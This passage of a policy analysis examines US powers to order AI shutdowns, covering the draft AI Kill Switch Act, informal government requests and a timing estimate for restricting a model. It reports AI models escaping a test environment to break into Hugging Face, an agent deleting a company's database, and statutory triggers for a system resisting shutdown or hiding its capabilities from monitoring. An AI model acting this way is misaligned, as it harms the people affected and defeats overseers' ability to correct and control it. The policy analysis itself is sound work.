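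CAISI is currently too small for this. Rasser puts its staff at roughly 30 and its total funding since 2024 at about $30 million, about a tenth of what its British counterpart spends. Keeping one expert on duty at all times takes about five people, or a sixth of that staff. CAISI also has no power to order anything, and its director serves at the pleasure of the Commerce Secretary, which makes it hard for a company to see its findings as independent. Familiarity between government officials and companies also has risks, as the FBI's exigent letters showed.

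### A binding order

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill on July 23, 2026 that would replace the request with an order. The bill followed OpenAI's disclosure that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended, and he joins the leadership of the new Democratic House majority in January.

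A draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to stop the model from running, end users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. They would also have to report an incident within 15 days of learning of it.

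The Secretary of Homeland Security could give an emergency order after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, if the Secretary determined that a "covered incident" had occurred. The draft has four kinds of incident:

- interference with an instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of damage
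- concealment by the system of its capabilities, intentions or actions from monitoring
- loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend

The company would have to carry out the order "as soon as practicable", with no deadline in hours. It would also have to preserve the model, notify users where possible and confirm that it had obeyed. It would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force during the review. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Each day of defying an order could cost $20 million, which is about two weeks of revenue from the model for the smallest company the bill covers.

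Lieu (2026), in *AI is already too powerful*, argues that emergencies are "the wrong time to invent procedure". He describes the June order as an improvised use of a trade law that left no option between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown, and compares his bill to the recall powers that regulators have over food, toys and cars. A statute would also add accountability, since the draft requires a report to Congress on every order, whereas the Commerce Department never published its June directive. A company that disagreed could obey first and argue afterwards, so the need to persuade it would no longer delay the restriction.

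However, the draft's triggers don't fit the cases Lieu uses to support it. Amazon's researchers had shown that people could misuse Fable 5, but nobody had reported deaths, large losses or a model acting on its own. The government therefore probably could not have issued an emergency order in June and would have had to fall back on export controls. The Hugging Face attack may not qualify either, because the draft excludes incidents in "red-teaming or other structured testing" and, as Broadband Breakfast points out, the attack began inside a test with a model that OpenAI had not released. The government could reply that a test is no longer controlled once the model has escaped.

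The loss-of-control trigger has the opposite problem. Lieu describes an AI agent that deleted a software company's database and then wrote that it should have asked first. If the agent ran on a covered model, the incident could count as pursuing an unintended goal, though few people would want the Department of Homeland Security to shut down a model over it. The draft requires the response to be "proportionate" to the incident, but the Secretary would decide what that meant. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objects that it remains unclear who would use such powers, what they would switch off and when that would be justified. The draft specifies who gives the order and lists the possible actions, so the most serious of these questions is when a shutdown would be justified.

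CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* argues that a compulsory off switch would give attackers a target inside systems on which banks and power grids may come to depend. The Clipper Chip was a 1993 encryption device with built-in access for the US government, and researchers soon found a flaw that let others abuse that access. The comparison is weak for models that run on the developer's own servers. Developers can already switch these off, as Anthropic did with two models in one evening without any such law, and the draft leaves the switch with the company. The risk is greater for products built on top of those models, especially if a shutdown would disable something essential. Under the draft, the department would consider that danger and whether to require companies to be able to move customers to a backup system or an earlier version.

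Foreign customers may care more about who can order the switch's use than about how it works. CyberScoop asks which foreign government would want American AI agents on those terms. The concern predates the bill. The day before it was introduced, Reuters reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked diplomats to push back on talk of an American "kill switch", according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). A law with published triggers might reassure some of those customers more than the unwritten power they saw in June.

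### Informal pressure on companies

If no law requires compliance, a restriction request depends on the company's agreement, and a company may not feel free to refuse. The Global Network Initiative, whose members include technology and phone companies, academics and civil society groups, held a call on government demands involving AI models. *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026) describes how members and outside experts discussed requests for users' data and the challenges companies face when governments ask them to restrict AI content or functions.

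One subject of the call, the "reverse search", is relevant to restrictions as well as data requests. Police normally ask a company about a user they have already identified, but in a reverse search they ask which user typed a particular prompt. A government could similarly ask a company to block everyone who uses a model in a certain way, and Lieu's draft includes suspending a "use pattern". To comply, the company would have to search the conversations of many people who aren't suspected of anything.

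The Global Network Initiative's earlier *GNI Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI* lists informal influence as one of five types of government intervention in AI, alongside hard governance, soft governance, investment and procurement, according to its summary for companies. Informal requests are hard to challenge because there may be no written order to take to court. Users may never learn that the government asked.

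Under section 2702, a phone company can refuse an emergency request without a legal penalty. Anthropic did not have that freedom in June, when a directive came within hours of its objections. A company that remembers this may agree to the next phone request without testing the evidence. Maldonado warns that companies may also cooperate less and report fewer weaknesses if they face recalls for doing so.

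Critics of the June order also worried about who can start the process. CEPA, a Washington think tank, noted that the US and British governments had both reviewed Fable 5 before its release, yet it went offline within 24 hours of a corporate complaint. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* asks whether the government can now shut down a model over any newly found vulnerability, regardless of who reports it. Rasser objects to a system in which outcomes depend on "which chief executive has which secretary's cell phone number". Amazon invests in Anthropic and competes with it, so its report deserved an independent check, even if accurate.

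Informal requests have the advantage of speed, and they can be narrow, as the one about the telecom company was. If officials could act only through formal orders, they might wait longer and then demand more.

A sensible compromise would let officials ask by phone but require a written request soon afterwards, stating the evidence and the legal basis. If the document did not arrive, the restriction would end automatically. The FBI promised paperwork for its exigent letters, but the phone companies had no rule that set a consequence if a subpoena never came. Automatic expiry is easier to apply to a restriction, which the company can lift, than to records an agent has already read.

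### One request at three sizes

A hypothetical case gives a rough idea of the time involved. At 2 a.m. on a Saturday, a national cybersecurity agency tells an AI company that someone is using its model to write code for attacks on water utilities, and asks the company to restrict the model. The request goes to the company's existing response team, which has a form, a list of officials' phone numbers, and engineers and executives on call. The company runs the model on its own servers, sells it through one cloud partner, and already has a filter that can block the dangerous capability.

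Times are in minutes. An asterisk marks a time that rests on a measured or reported case, and all the others are assumptions.

| Stage | Block one account | Disable one capability | Withdraw the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the form | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Call the official back | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Check the evidence | 10 | 60 | 120 |
| Reach someone who can approve | 5 | 30 | 75* |
| Decide | 10 | 30 | 60 |
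| Make the change and confirm it | 5 | 112* | 70* |
| Total | 45 minutes | 4 hours 7 minutes | 5 hours 40 minutes |

The 75 minutes is how long Amodei reportedly took to answer the government's call. The 70 minutes is the visible part of the June shutdown, from Anthropic's public notice until users had lost access. The 112 minutes is how long Anthropic needed to restore Fable 5 to a menu after a fault on launch day. Turning on a filter is a different job, but it also means changing a live product, and engineers would want to check that the filter did not block ordinary work. Each of these figures comes from a single case.

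Every stage of the estimate for one account is an assumption, but the total falls within the 30 to 70 minutes that a large company probably needs for a simple emergency disclosure. The two tasks are similar, since in both an analyst has to find one account and act on it. The estimate for a whole model is much weaker, because 195 of its 340 minutes are assumptions.

Calling the official back takes 10 minutes in each case. That is more than a fifth of the time it takes to block an account but only 3% of the time it takes to withdraw a model, so the company could call two officials at different agencies before a withdrawal with little delay. It could also look for an executive while engineers check the evidence, which would cut the time to withdraw a model to 4 hours 25 minutes and the time to remove one capability to 3 hours 37 minutes.

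An hour to decide on a withdrawal is optimistic if the two sides disagree. On June 12, they failed to agree in the 4 hours and 21 minutes between the government's ultimatum and the directive. If the decision took that long, the withdrawal would take about nine hours, roughly as long as it did in June, when some of these stages overlapped. Agreeing in advance on how to measure severity would probably save more time than any improvement in staffing.

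The estimated time to restrict one capability depends almost entirely on whether a suitable filter already exists. When Anthropic had to train a new filter after Amazon's report, the work and the negotiations took more than two weeks. In an emergency, a company without one can only block accounts or withdraw the whole model, so companies would have to build intermediate options, such as filters, beforehand.

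Blocking the suspicious accounts first would give everyone else time to examine the evidence. That helps only if the attacker can't open another account, as the Tumbler Ridge shooter did after OpenAI banned her first one.
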